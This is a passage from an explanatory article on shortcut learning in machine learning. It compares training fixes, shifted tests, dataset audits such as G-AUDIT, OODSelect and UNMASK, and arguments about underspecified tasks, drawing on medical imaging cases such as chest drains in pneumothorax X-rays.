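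| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation with rebalancing gave the most consistent results. On the chest X-rays, though, it scored only 0.01 higher than rebalancing alone, far less than the variation between training runs, and distance correlation without rebalancing was barely better than ordinary training. The evidence for combining them is stronger on the retinal scans, where the combination scored 0.98 in every run, to within rounding, while rebalancing alone varied by about 0.09 around its average. Mutual information did about as well without rebalancing, but needed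 many more rounds of training.

The two best methods removed more information about the confounder than you would guess from their scores alone. After ordinary training on the X-rays, a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the disease part of the representation 85% of the time. Rebalancing reduced this to 67%, and adding distance correlation reduced it to 54%, close to chance. Yet the two methods were almost equally good at detecting fluid on the reversed test. As in the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, the information that remained in the representation seems to have had little effect on the answers.

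The benefit also depended on how strongly the confounder predicted the label in training. For the digits, the methods made little difference until the confounder matched the label more than 85% of the time, but at 98% the best ones raised the AUROC by 0.25 to 0.30. On the X-rays, several methods helped at weaker correlations. All of the methods needed a label for the confounder on every training image. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, and the researchers knew which retinal scans they had filtered, but few hospitals would think to record where a patient's shoulders were in the image.

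## Second view: shortcuts are a fault of testing

Better training can remove a shortcut once someone has found it, but the usual tests give developers little reason to look. Researchers who hold the second view blame how the field measures success. A shortcut can match or beat the intended rule on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring model may well keep one that relies on a shortcut.

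Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI research as a whole in *The Case for Model Science*. Researchers judge progress mainly by scores on benchmarks, the shared tests they use to compare models, so they gain more from building the next model than from studying the last one. When a newer model overtakes an old one, interest in the old one drops, even if it is still widely used. Biecek and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers optimise for a benchmark until models do well on it, possibly without the ability it is meant to measure, and then move on to a new benchmark.

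This view explains why shortcuts persist, but not how they arise. A better test would not have changed what the pneumonia model learned from its X-rays, though it could have kept a hospital from relying on it. Researchers can also tune their models to a shifted test. Those who tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits, for example, used the test data to choose their settings.

### What each kind of test can prove

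The simplest shifted test uses data from a new site. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* compared ordinary tests with outside ones on 13 clinical datasets from 207,487 patients, including X-rays, heart recordings and discharge summaries. The ordinary tests overestimated accuracy by 20% on average. The researchers could predict the outside accuracy to within 4% on average by estimating how much each model relied on biases in how its data was collected.

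As with the camera traps, a drop in performance at a new site doesn't show what caused it. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* therefore makes testing on independent data the second of four steps in checking models that predict which proteins interact. The first step compares models on an ordinary test. If performance then drops on independent data, the auditor moves to the third step, which is to suggest a cause, alter the data or the model accordingly, and check whether the result changes as expected. The fourth step is to remove the bias.

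Researchers design tests with conflicting cues when they already suspect that a model relies on a particular cue. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives two examples with hair colour. In the first, everyone in the training photographs had black hair, so hair colour could not help to predict the answer, yet the model became less confident when everyone in the test had grey hair. In the second, hair colour was correlated with gender in training, and when the researchers reversed the correlation, the model's predictions reversed too. Only the second result shows that the model was using hair colour to choose between answers, since the first could simply mean that grey hair was unfamiliar.

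These tests also need enough examples in which the cues conflict. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that corrected models did much better on the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions, than on the final test. Some validation sets contained only two examples of a rare group. A model that guesses between two answers has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a developer who tries 20 such models can expect about five perfect scores. On one version of the CelebA hair-colour task, the best place in the network to apply the correction was different on the validation data than on the test.

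A tester can also remove an input that the task needs, as Gu and colleagues did with the images in medical exam questions. A score above chance then shows that the model can predict some answers from other information, though it may still use the image when it has one. The reverse test is a baseline that uses only the suspected cue, such as the rule that ranked X-rays by hospital. This shows how well a shortcut could score on the data, but not whether a particular model has learned it.

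The most direct evidence that a model uses a cue comes from changing only that cue. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang on teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. They combined five models with four ways of organising the teams' discussion to make 20 teams. Each team read about a 47-year-old man with chest pain, and then the same case with the word "Black" added. The teams rated the second version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and equally urgent in the other three.

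The word clearly affected the decision in this case. The edit can't show whether it should have, which is a medical and ethical question, and the change could go the other way for another complaint. The experiment also depended on somebody suspecting that race was a cue, a weakness shared by most tests that use conflicting cues or cue-only baselines.

### A good average at a new site can hide a reversal

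Developers can test a model at a new site without suspecting a particular shortcut, but they usually reduce the result to one average. In an invented example, model A beats model B at the hospital where both were trained, and both are then tested on 1,000 patients at a second hospital. For 300 of these patients, A is right 95% of the time and B 50%. For the other 700, A is right 70% of the time and B 80%. Overall, A scores 77.5% and B 71%, so A looks like the better choice even though B is more accurate for the group of 700.

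Many studies have found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary tests also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where the relationship was negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals inside datasets where the overall relationship was positive.

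Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data. It records each model's accuracy on an ordinary test and whether the model classifies each example from the new setting correctly. It then searches for a subset $s$ of a chosen size $S$ that makes the correlation as low as possible:

$$\min_{s}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |s| = S$$

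Each accuracy is a list with one entry per model. Trying every subset would take too long, so the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty for missing the chosen subset size. The researchers then check the correlation on models not used in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they reported for each dataset with a correlation below −0.3, with percentages calculated from the counts.

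| Task and new setting | Models | Examples in new setting | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Objects, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| Objects, another photograph collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wild animals, another camera trap | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
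| Tumours in tissue slides, first new hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Tumours in tissue slides, second new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Toxic online comments, other demographic groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |

In the most striking case, the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the X-rays from the new hospital system but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. It would not necessarily be the worst, because a correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency, and many models that did well on the ordinary test would still do well on such a subset.

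An algorithm that searches for subsets where the correlation reverses will usually find some, so its results need checking. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting hard cases. The reversal was weaker but still present when the researchers searched with one family of network designs and checked with another.

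These checks don't fully show that shortcuts caused the reversals. If two hospitals label the same findings differently, a model that learns the first hospital's labelling habits well will disagree more with the second hospital's labels, even if it looks only at the lungs. Noisy training labels can also contribute. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on coloured digits showed the usual positive relationship when few training labels were wrong and a negative one when many were. On noisy data, the relationship stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label.

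OODSelect also finds where models fail without explaining why. In the camera-trap data, the selected pictures tended to be infrared or show partly hidden animals, while the rejected ones tended to show animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. In the chest X-rays, the group of conditions called "Pleural Other" had a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall, a fairly small difference. The researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected photographs apart, but the descriptions were unreliable. For tissue slides, they had too little information about the images to attempt an explanation.

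The method may be less informative about general-purpose models. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that link images and text without training them on these tasks, the correlations on the selected subsets stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both settings were new to those models, or possibly both were already in their training data. The search also takes a lot of computation, but the researchers have published their subsets so that others don't have to repeat it.

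### Auditing the data before training

A developer can look for possible shortcuts before training a model for the task. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for doing this that Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported that the study had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

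G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. The first, utility, measures how much someone could learn about the label from the attribute alone. It is based on mutual information:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty left after learning the attribute $A$. The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a network can't use an attribute it can't detect, and using one unrelated to the label doesn't improve its predictions.

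Measuring detectability takes care, because if one clinic sees most of the cancer patients, a network might guess the clinic by recognising the disease. Where the disease affects how the image looks, the researchers train separate attribute detectors for each diagnosis, so that the detectors can't rely on the diagnosis.

They audited 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign, and excluded any with missing attributes:

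| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The image dimensions probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same shape before the audit, yet the network could still recover the original height. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility in this dataset, so a check for detectability alone would have ranked it too high. (A model could still be less accurate on some skin colours for other reasons.)

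To find out how much damage a utility as low as 0.05 could do, on a scale where 1 means that the attribute gives the label away, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it matched the label. They trained a model on each version and tested it with the link between mark and label reversed. At utilities like those of year and image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and the link would rarely be completely reversed in a real clinic.

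They also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, where the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty can indicate both, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&Health illustrates the tool with a clinic that often put rulers in its photographs, but rulers are not among the attributes that Drenkow and colleagues list for the skin images. They also suggest that the tool would automatically detect cues such as chest drains, but it could do so only if the dataset recorded which patients had one. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), did identify nearly invisible artefacts in tests involving hundreds of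 trained models.

A high score on both measures doesn't prove a fault either. A genuine symptom would also be useful and detectable, so Drenkow and colleagues leave the final judgement to people who know the field.

### Letting a language model suggest the cues

With text, a language model can suggest cues that nobody has recorded. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a system that does this and then checks whether a classifier uses the cues.

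A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The system runs this code on the labelled data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks the examples where a pattern predicts the wrong label, and keeps the pattern only if the classifier gives that wrong label unusually often.

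A language model rewrites texts to remove each remaining pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably after the edit, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier was using the pattern.

On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, the system found ten patterns, including the word overlap and negation that earlier researchers had found by hand. BERT used nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. Neither model used a pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though the pattern raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. A developer who looked only at the data would have considered it a likely shortcut.

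The system also flagged no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews, where the task was to tell positive from negative. It tested 13 patterns, mostly involving words that express an opinion, and removing them barely changed the classifier's answers. This is some evidence that the system avoids false alarms. The classifier may still have relied on such words, because an edit that keeps a review negative presumably has to leave or add other negative wording.

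UNMASK also partly meets the main objection to better training, which is that someone has to name the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava used its patterns to form groups for last-layer retraining on a set of online comments. BERT's worst-group accuracy in recognising toxic comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported with groups labelled by hand. The patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities in the dataset but missed "male" and "female". On HANS, the word-overlap test, the best remedy raised BERT's accuracy only from about 52% to 65%, leaving much of the problem unsolved.

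In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct answer. When a text contains several suspect patterns, the system usually removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each one. The system also can't find a cue that doesn't fit into a line of code, such as a writing style. BERT and RoBERTa are old models. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier work had established which shortcuts they exploit.

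Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to a newer kind of data, RewardBench2, which tests the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training. In the safety questions, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal had the same label. They did not test whether any reward model relied on this pattern, so it is only a suspected shortcut.

### Heat maps, clusters and a cycle of corrections

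For images, explanations of a model's decisions can suggest cues even when testers have no list of suspected cues to start from. One common kind of heat map is made by dividing the score for the model's answer backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. Someone who views a few of these maps could easily miss a cue that affects one picture in fifty, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps by computer, a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). A small cluster of unusual maps may mean that the model uses a different rule for those pictures, as it did for the horses with copyright tags.

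Pahde and colleagues tested such methods on several medical tasks. In a melanoma classifier, clustering the heat maps picked out images with a black circle from a microscope, because the circle always appears in the same place, but not images with rulers, which can lie anywhere. Clustering the contributions of the network's internal units did pick out the ruler images, since those units respond to a ruler wherever it is. The researchers also grouped the units themselves and found some that responded to rulers, hair or a bluish tint.

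Their correction cycle, Reveal2Revise, has four steps. In the first, the computer presents unusual clusters, and a person decides which ones reflect a shortcut. The second step builds a model of the cue from a few example images, by finding a direction $h$ in the network's internal numbers that separates images with the cue from images without it. The bias score of a new image $x$ is then

$$s_{\text{bias}} = h^{\top} a(x)$$

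where $a(x)$ is the list of internal numbers for that image. People inspect the images with the highest scores, correct the labels, and recalculate the direction. This saves them from searching the whole dataset for rulers. The same direction can produce a heat map of the ruler itself, which shows where it is in each image.

The third step changes the classifier. Developers can retrain it with a penalty for responding to that direction, or remove the direction from its internal numbers whenever it makes a prediction. Removal takes less computation but can damage useful features that overlap with the cue. For instance, a network may represent the colours of a melanoma and natural skin tone in similar ways. One variant reduces the damage by applying the correction only to images that seem to contain the cue. In the last step, developers test the classifier again, for instance by pasting the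 cue onto clean images, and repeat the cycle if necessary.

Searching for outliers can miss a very common shortcut, because it may not look unusual. The researchers added timestamps to images of the digestive tract and static noise to heart recordings, and found that these dominant cues did not always stand out as outliers. Methods that describe the model's typical strategies could help find such shortcuts. An artificial increase in the brightness of chest X-rays was hard to see among the network's units but easy to find by clustering its explanations. Every artefact in the study was found by at least one method, but the researchers already knew the artefacts were there. A rare cluster can also be a valid response to a rare sign of disease, so the method still depends on the person who interprets it.

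### Audits of what a model encodes

Some audits use only a model's internal representations, or embeddings. This is convenient when a company provides the embeddings but not the model. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in a free software package. It tests whether embeddings differ by sex, age or race among patients with the same label, and counts how many methods find a difference.

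They compared 13 of the methods on artificial data and real images. Three methods reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that had none. Twelve of the methods could run on the artificial data, and counting a shortcut only when at least seven of them flagged it eliminated the false alarms. However, this rule missed the weakest shortcuts, which only five methods flagged.

On chest X-rays from one large collection, six to eight of the 13 methods detected sex in the embeddings, or three to five of ten without the three unreliable methods. On a second collection, no more than six of the 13 flagged any attribute, or three of ten without the unreliable methods. The researchers conclude that demographic information is detectable at both institutions, but their methods agree only modestly. For each model, exactly the same methods flagged age and race, which the researchers take as a sign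 that yes-or-no thresholds hide real differences between attributes.

Even complete agreement would show only that the embeddings encode an attribute. An auditor would still have to remove the signal and see whether the predictions change, as Kim and colleagues did for sex in their chest X-ray study.

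## Third view: shortcuts hide in vague tasks

An audit can show that a classifier responds to rulers or chest drains, but someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. People who hold the third view think developers often can't decide because they never settled exactly what the model was for, and recommend stating the task more narrowly before collecting data or choosing a test.

On this view, a model takes a shortcut only relative to an intended rule, so a developer who hasn't settled on a rule has nothing to compare the model with. Many decision rules would count as success at "read chest X-rays" or "understand language", so a model that used a strange cue wouldn't clearly be doing anything wrong. The waterbird classifier had the same problem on a small scale, because whether it should use the water depended on its purpose.

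A narrow specification states the model's purpose, users and setting, and which cues it may use. Each of these affects the test. If a model is meant to help night staff in an emergency department, the test should contain patients nobody has treated yet. If the model must not use the scanner as a cue, the test should break the link between scanner and diagnosis. Developers can then reject a model for failing a stated requirement, without first agreeing on whether some correlation is spurious.

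### Three things that can be narrow

People use "narrow" to describe the specification, the training data and the test, and each can be narrow while the others are broad. The table gives invented examples for a model that reads chest X-rays.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Flag untreated collapsed lungs in adults arriving at an emergency department | Read chest X-rays |
| Training data | One hospital and one type of scanner | Many hospitals, scanners and kinds of patient |
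| Test | One overall score at the same hospital | Separate scores by hospital, scanner and treatment |

The third view favours narrowing only the specification, not the data or the test. A narrow specification often needs broader data and a broader test. For example, testers need X-rays from several scanners to check that a model ignores the scanner. Narrow data or a narrow test may even create shortcuts.

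### Models that tie on the ordinary test

The most detailed evidence that developers need to state more requirements comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They studied whole training pipelines, meaning the data, the model's design, the training procedure and the ordinary test. Let $R(f)$ be the average error of a decision rule $f$ on data like the training data, $R_{\min}$ the lowest error the pipeline can reach, and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The rules that the ordinary test can't tell apart are roughly

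$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

A pipeline is underspecified if this set contains many rules. This is a problem when those rules behave differently on other data, because training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. A $\beta$ of 0.3 and a $D$ of 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do a $\beta$ of 0.7 and a $D$ of 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected in the first case and about 5% in the second. More precise early counts wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but a study of how long patients stay infectious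 would.

In their neural network experiments, the researchers trained the same model many times, usually changing only the random numbers used in training. They then compared the resulting models on stress tests, each of which checks a particular requirement, such as handling blurred pictures.

| Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated pictures: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
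| 30 larger image classifiers | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 versions of BERT, matching pronouns to people | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 100 versions of BERT, rating how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |

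In the pronoun stress test, the sentence itself shows whom "he" or "she" refers to, but a model can also go by whether mostly men or mostly women do the job. Some copies relied on this stereotype far more than others. Their reliance on it had almost no relation to their accuracy on the ordinary test, so a model didn't need the stereotype to be accurate.

The medical results were less dramatic. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a skin-disease model also seemed to vary in accuracy on particular skin types, but the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one of the four types the researchers checked.

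Another of their cases does not fit a simple version of the third view well, because the task was already quite specific. The model used hospital records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. But nobody had settled whether it could use the timing and choice of blood tests, which depend on ward routines as well as on the patient's health. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the less relevant blood tests, 15 versions of the model did worse and differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their random numbers mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different moments. The task needed to specify which cues the model could use, as well as the disease, the patients and the deadline.

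Excluding a cue doesn't always lower a model's score on the ordinary test. In a preliminary check, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on that test as one trained with it. D'Amour and colleagues expect this when several rules score equally well, because an added requirement then only selects among them. They distinguish such cases from structural failures, in which the unintended cue improves the ordinary score. Their example is the surgical ink on moles, which reflects a doctor's judgement and may therefore contain information that the rest of the picture lacks. The hospital cue for pneumonia similarly raised the model's score at the training hospitals. Ruling out such a cue will probably lower the score on the ordinary test.

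Developers have to turn a better-worded requirement into different data, a constraint on training or a stress test, because wording alone doesn't change what a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues recommend building stress tests from the needs of each application instead of relying on standard benchmarks. Passing one stress test was usually a poor predictor of passing another, so a developer can't substitute a convenient test for the relevant one.

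### When the input doesn't determine the answer

A task can also be underspecified because the input lacks the information needed to answer. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, gave language models sentences that don't indicate a person's gender, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and measured how likely the models were to fill the gap with a male or a female pronoun.

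McMilin distinguishes this from shortcut learning, in which the input does determine the answer but another cue is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a principle of least effort. McMilin calls the use of irrelevant cues in unanswerable cases a "method of last resort".

In most of the model families, from BERT to GPT-3.5, the balance between male and female pronouns shifted with the date in the sentence. Model size had little effect, although the largest model was over 1,000 times the size of the smallest. McMilin suggests that sources such as Wikipedia may cover men and women more unequally for some periods than for others, which would link dates to gender in the text but not in the world. This is a hypothesis, since McMilin had no access to most of the models' training data.

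The irrelevant date mattered much less when the sentence determined the answer. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", switching between an early and a late date changed the pronoun probabilities of one model, RoBERTa-large, by only 0.1 points. The change was 9.3 points when "the patient" replaced "the man". McMilin used this difference to detect unanswerable sentences. The method's balanced accuracy on 480 sentences was about 85% for the two best models and 60% to 77% for the other nine, compared with 50% for guessing.

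The medical exam questions with their images removed are similar, because the remaining text was not supposed to determine the diagnosis. Training a model to ignore one unhelpful clue wouldn't make such a question answerable. The tester has to supply the missing information or accept "cannot tell" as a correct answer.

### The case against "general" benchmarks

Vague tasks are common in tests of general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised using ImageNet and GLUE (a collection of English-language tests) to measure progress towards general vision or language understanding. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world.

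Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can be general in this way, because somebody has to choose its contents, often for practical reasons. GLUE began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, some of which were dropped because of problems such as licensing. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures whose location researchers could analyse came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to measure concrete, well-scoped tasks, and recommend other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for broader questions.

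Their paper mentions shortcuts only in passing, but they are easy to connect with its argument. GLUE includes MultiNLI, the sentence pairs on which BERT did well partly by checking for shared words. A developer who accepts the GLUE score as a measure of "language understanding" has no particular reason to object to that shortcut. If the stated task were to decide whether one sentence follows from another even when both use the same words, the test would clearly need pairs like those in HANS.

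Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) don't discuss shortcuts, but in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* they apply a similar argument to the aims of the whole field. Researchers disagree about what would count as achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such vagueness leads to claims that nobody can refute. They also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. They recommend that the field pursue many different, highly specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. They doubt that defining AGI better would be enough, partly because much of AGI's appeal is that it offers the field a single goal.

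*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes what a test for a particular use might look like. The paper points out that a scholar and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam, so a perfect score can't prove that the test-taker has the ability being tested. Someone building a product can avoid this problem by testing whether the system does the job, whatever abilities that takes.

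Saxon and colleagues give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. They presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, and doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the mistake. They suggest that a developer list the airline's rules and have a second language model play difficult customers, such as a stranded traveller or someone seeking a large discount. A program could then check each reply against the rules. Generating new conversations for every test would also make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering old ones. They ran no experiment to compare this proposal with ordinary benchmarks. They mention learned heuristics, which include shortcuts, only once, as one reason why benchmark scores mislead.

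Interviews suggest that people who choose models for products already distrust general benchmark scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy in the United States for *More than Marketing?*. A low score could rule a model out, but a high one was often not enough to approve it, and some teams had built their own tests. The sample was small, and some participants were recruited through others.

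These four works support a premise of the argument, that a high score on a loosely defined test is weak evidence that a model will do a particular job, but none of them tested whether narrowing a task exposes shortcuts. A general benchmark can still help researchers compare models, and a chatbot with thousands of uses can't have one narrow specification. Saxon and colleagues answer that whoever builds a product on such a model should write the specification for that product.

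### A collapsed lung, treated or untreated

The chest-drain case shows how much can depend on one word in a specification. In pneumothorax, air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out, so X-rays taken afterwards may show both the collapsed lung and the drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a copy of CheXNet trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then divided the test cases by whether there was a drain, and 80% had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.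 When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the other group.

(The three AUROC figures don't quite fit together. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, the overall figure would be 0.91.)

Untreated patients need the model most. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually much less dangerous and already known to the medical staff. The overall score hid the model's weaker performance on untreated patients because most patients in the test had been treated.

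If the task is "find a collapsed lung", a model can use the drain as a cue. The labels came from radiology reports and didn't distinguish treated from untreated patients, so a model that looked for drains would match most of the labels. Changing the task to "find an untreated collapsed lung" rules out this cue, because a drain suggests that the patient has already been treated. Every positive case in the test set must then be untreated, and patients with drains can serve as negative cases.

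Suppose a test contains 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with drains, and a crude model answers "collapsed" whenever it detects a drain. Under the first specification, the model finds 80 of the 100. Under the second, it finds none of the 20 untreated cases, and if the 80 patients with drains stay in the test as negatives, it raises 80 false alarms.

The real model clearly used more than the drain, since an AUROC of 0.77 without drains is well above guessing. The evidence that it used the drain at all is indirect. Treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not edit the drains out of the pictures. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes their interpretation more plausible. It examined why models detect collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. On a second large dataset, CheXpert, the difference was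 significant when drains occurred at their natural rates, but not when the researchers balanced them. They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap, though a gap that is no longer significant may still exist.

A radiologist found the drain by looking at errors, and the need for the word "untreated" became obvious only afterwards. This weakens the case for narrow specifications a little. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested naming the important subgroups in advance, which they call schema completion. For a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall, a radiologist labelled the fractures by place and appearance. The model caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that schema completion offers no protection against a subgroup left off the list.

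*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes a similar gap in tests that divide patients by recorded attributes. Automatic grouping can help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used it to sort the collapsed-lung cases by the model's internal numbers, 17% of the cases in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group.

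A narrow use can also leave the shortcut open. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* describes a model that flags possible emergencies when a radiologist may not look at an X-ray for some time, for example overnight. The model's makers warn against relying on it for small collapses. They also chose to limit false alarms, so that if 1% of patients had a collapsed lung, a radiologist would review about eight flagged X-rays for each real case. This specification settles which errors matter most, but limiting the size of the collapse does not by itself exclude the drain as a cue. The word "emergency" comes closer to excluding it, if the people who build the test take it to mean that nobody has treated the patient.

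### A wrong cue or a wrong target

A model can also fail because its labels record the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their need justified.

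This need not involve a shortcut. As may have happened with Amazon's hiring tool, a model can match its labels well and still favour the wrong people. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call the recorded quantity a proxy label. Other examples are using arrests to stand for crime, or a supervisor's reviews to stand for job performance. If need and cost were on the same scale, the model's error for a patient would split into two parts:

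$$\underbrace{f(x) - y^*}_{\text{error about need}} = \underbrace{f(x) - y}_{\text{error about cost}} + \underbrace{y - y^*}_{\text{gap between cost and need}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction, $y$ the recorded cost and $y^*$ the patient's need. A test that uses cost as the label measures only the first term on the right. Removing a cue may not help, because a correct prediction of cost may still be a wrong prediction of need.

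In practice, a model trained on the wrong target can look like one that relies on the wrong cue. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s neural network that learned from hospital records to associate asthma with a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because patients with both conditions received especially aggressive care. But doctors wanted to know who most needed a hospital bed, and marking asthma patients as low-risk could have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

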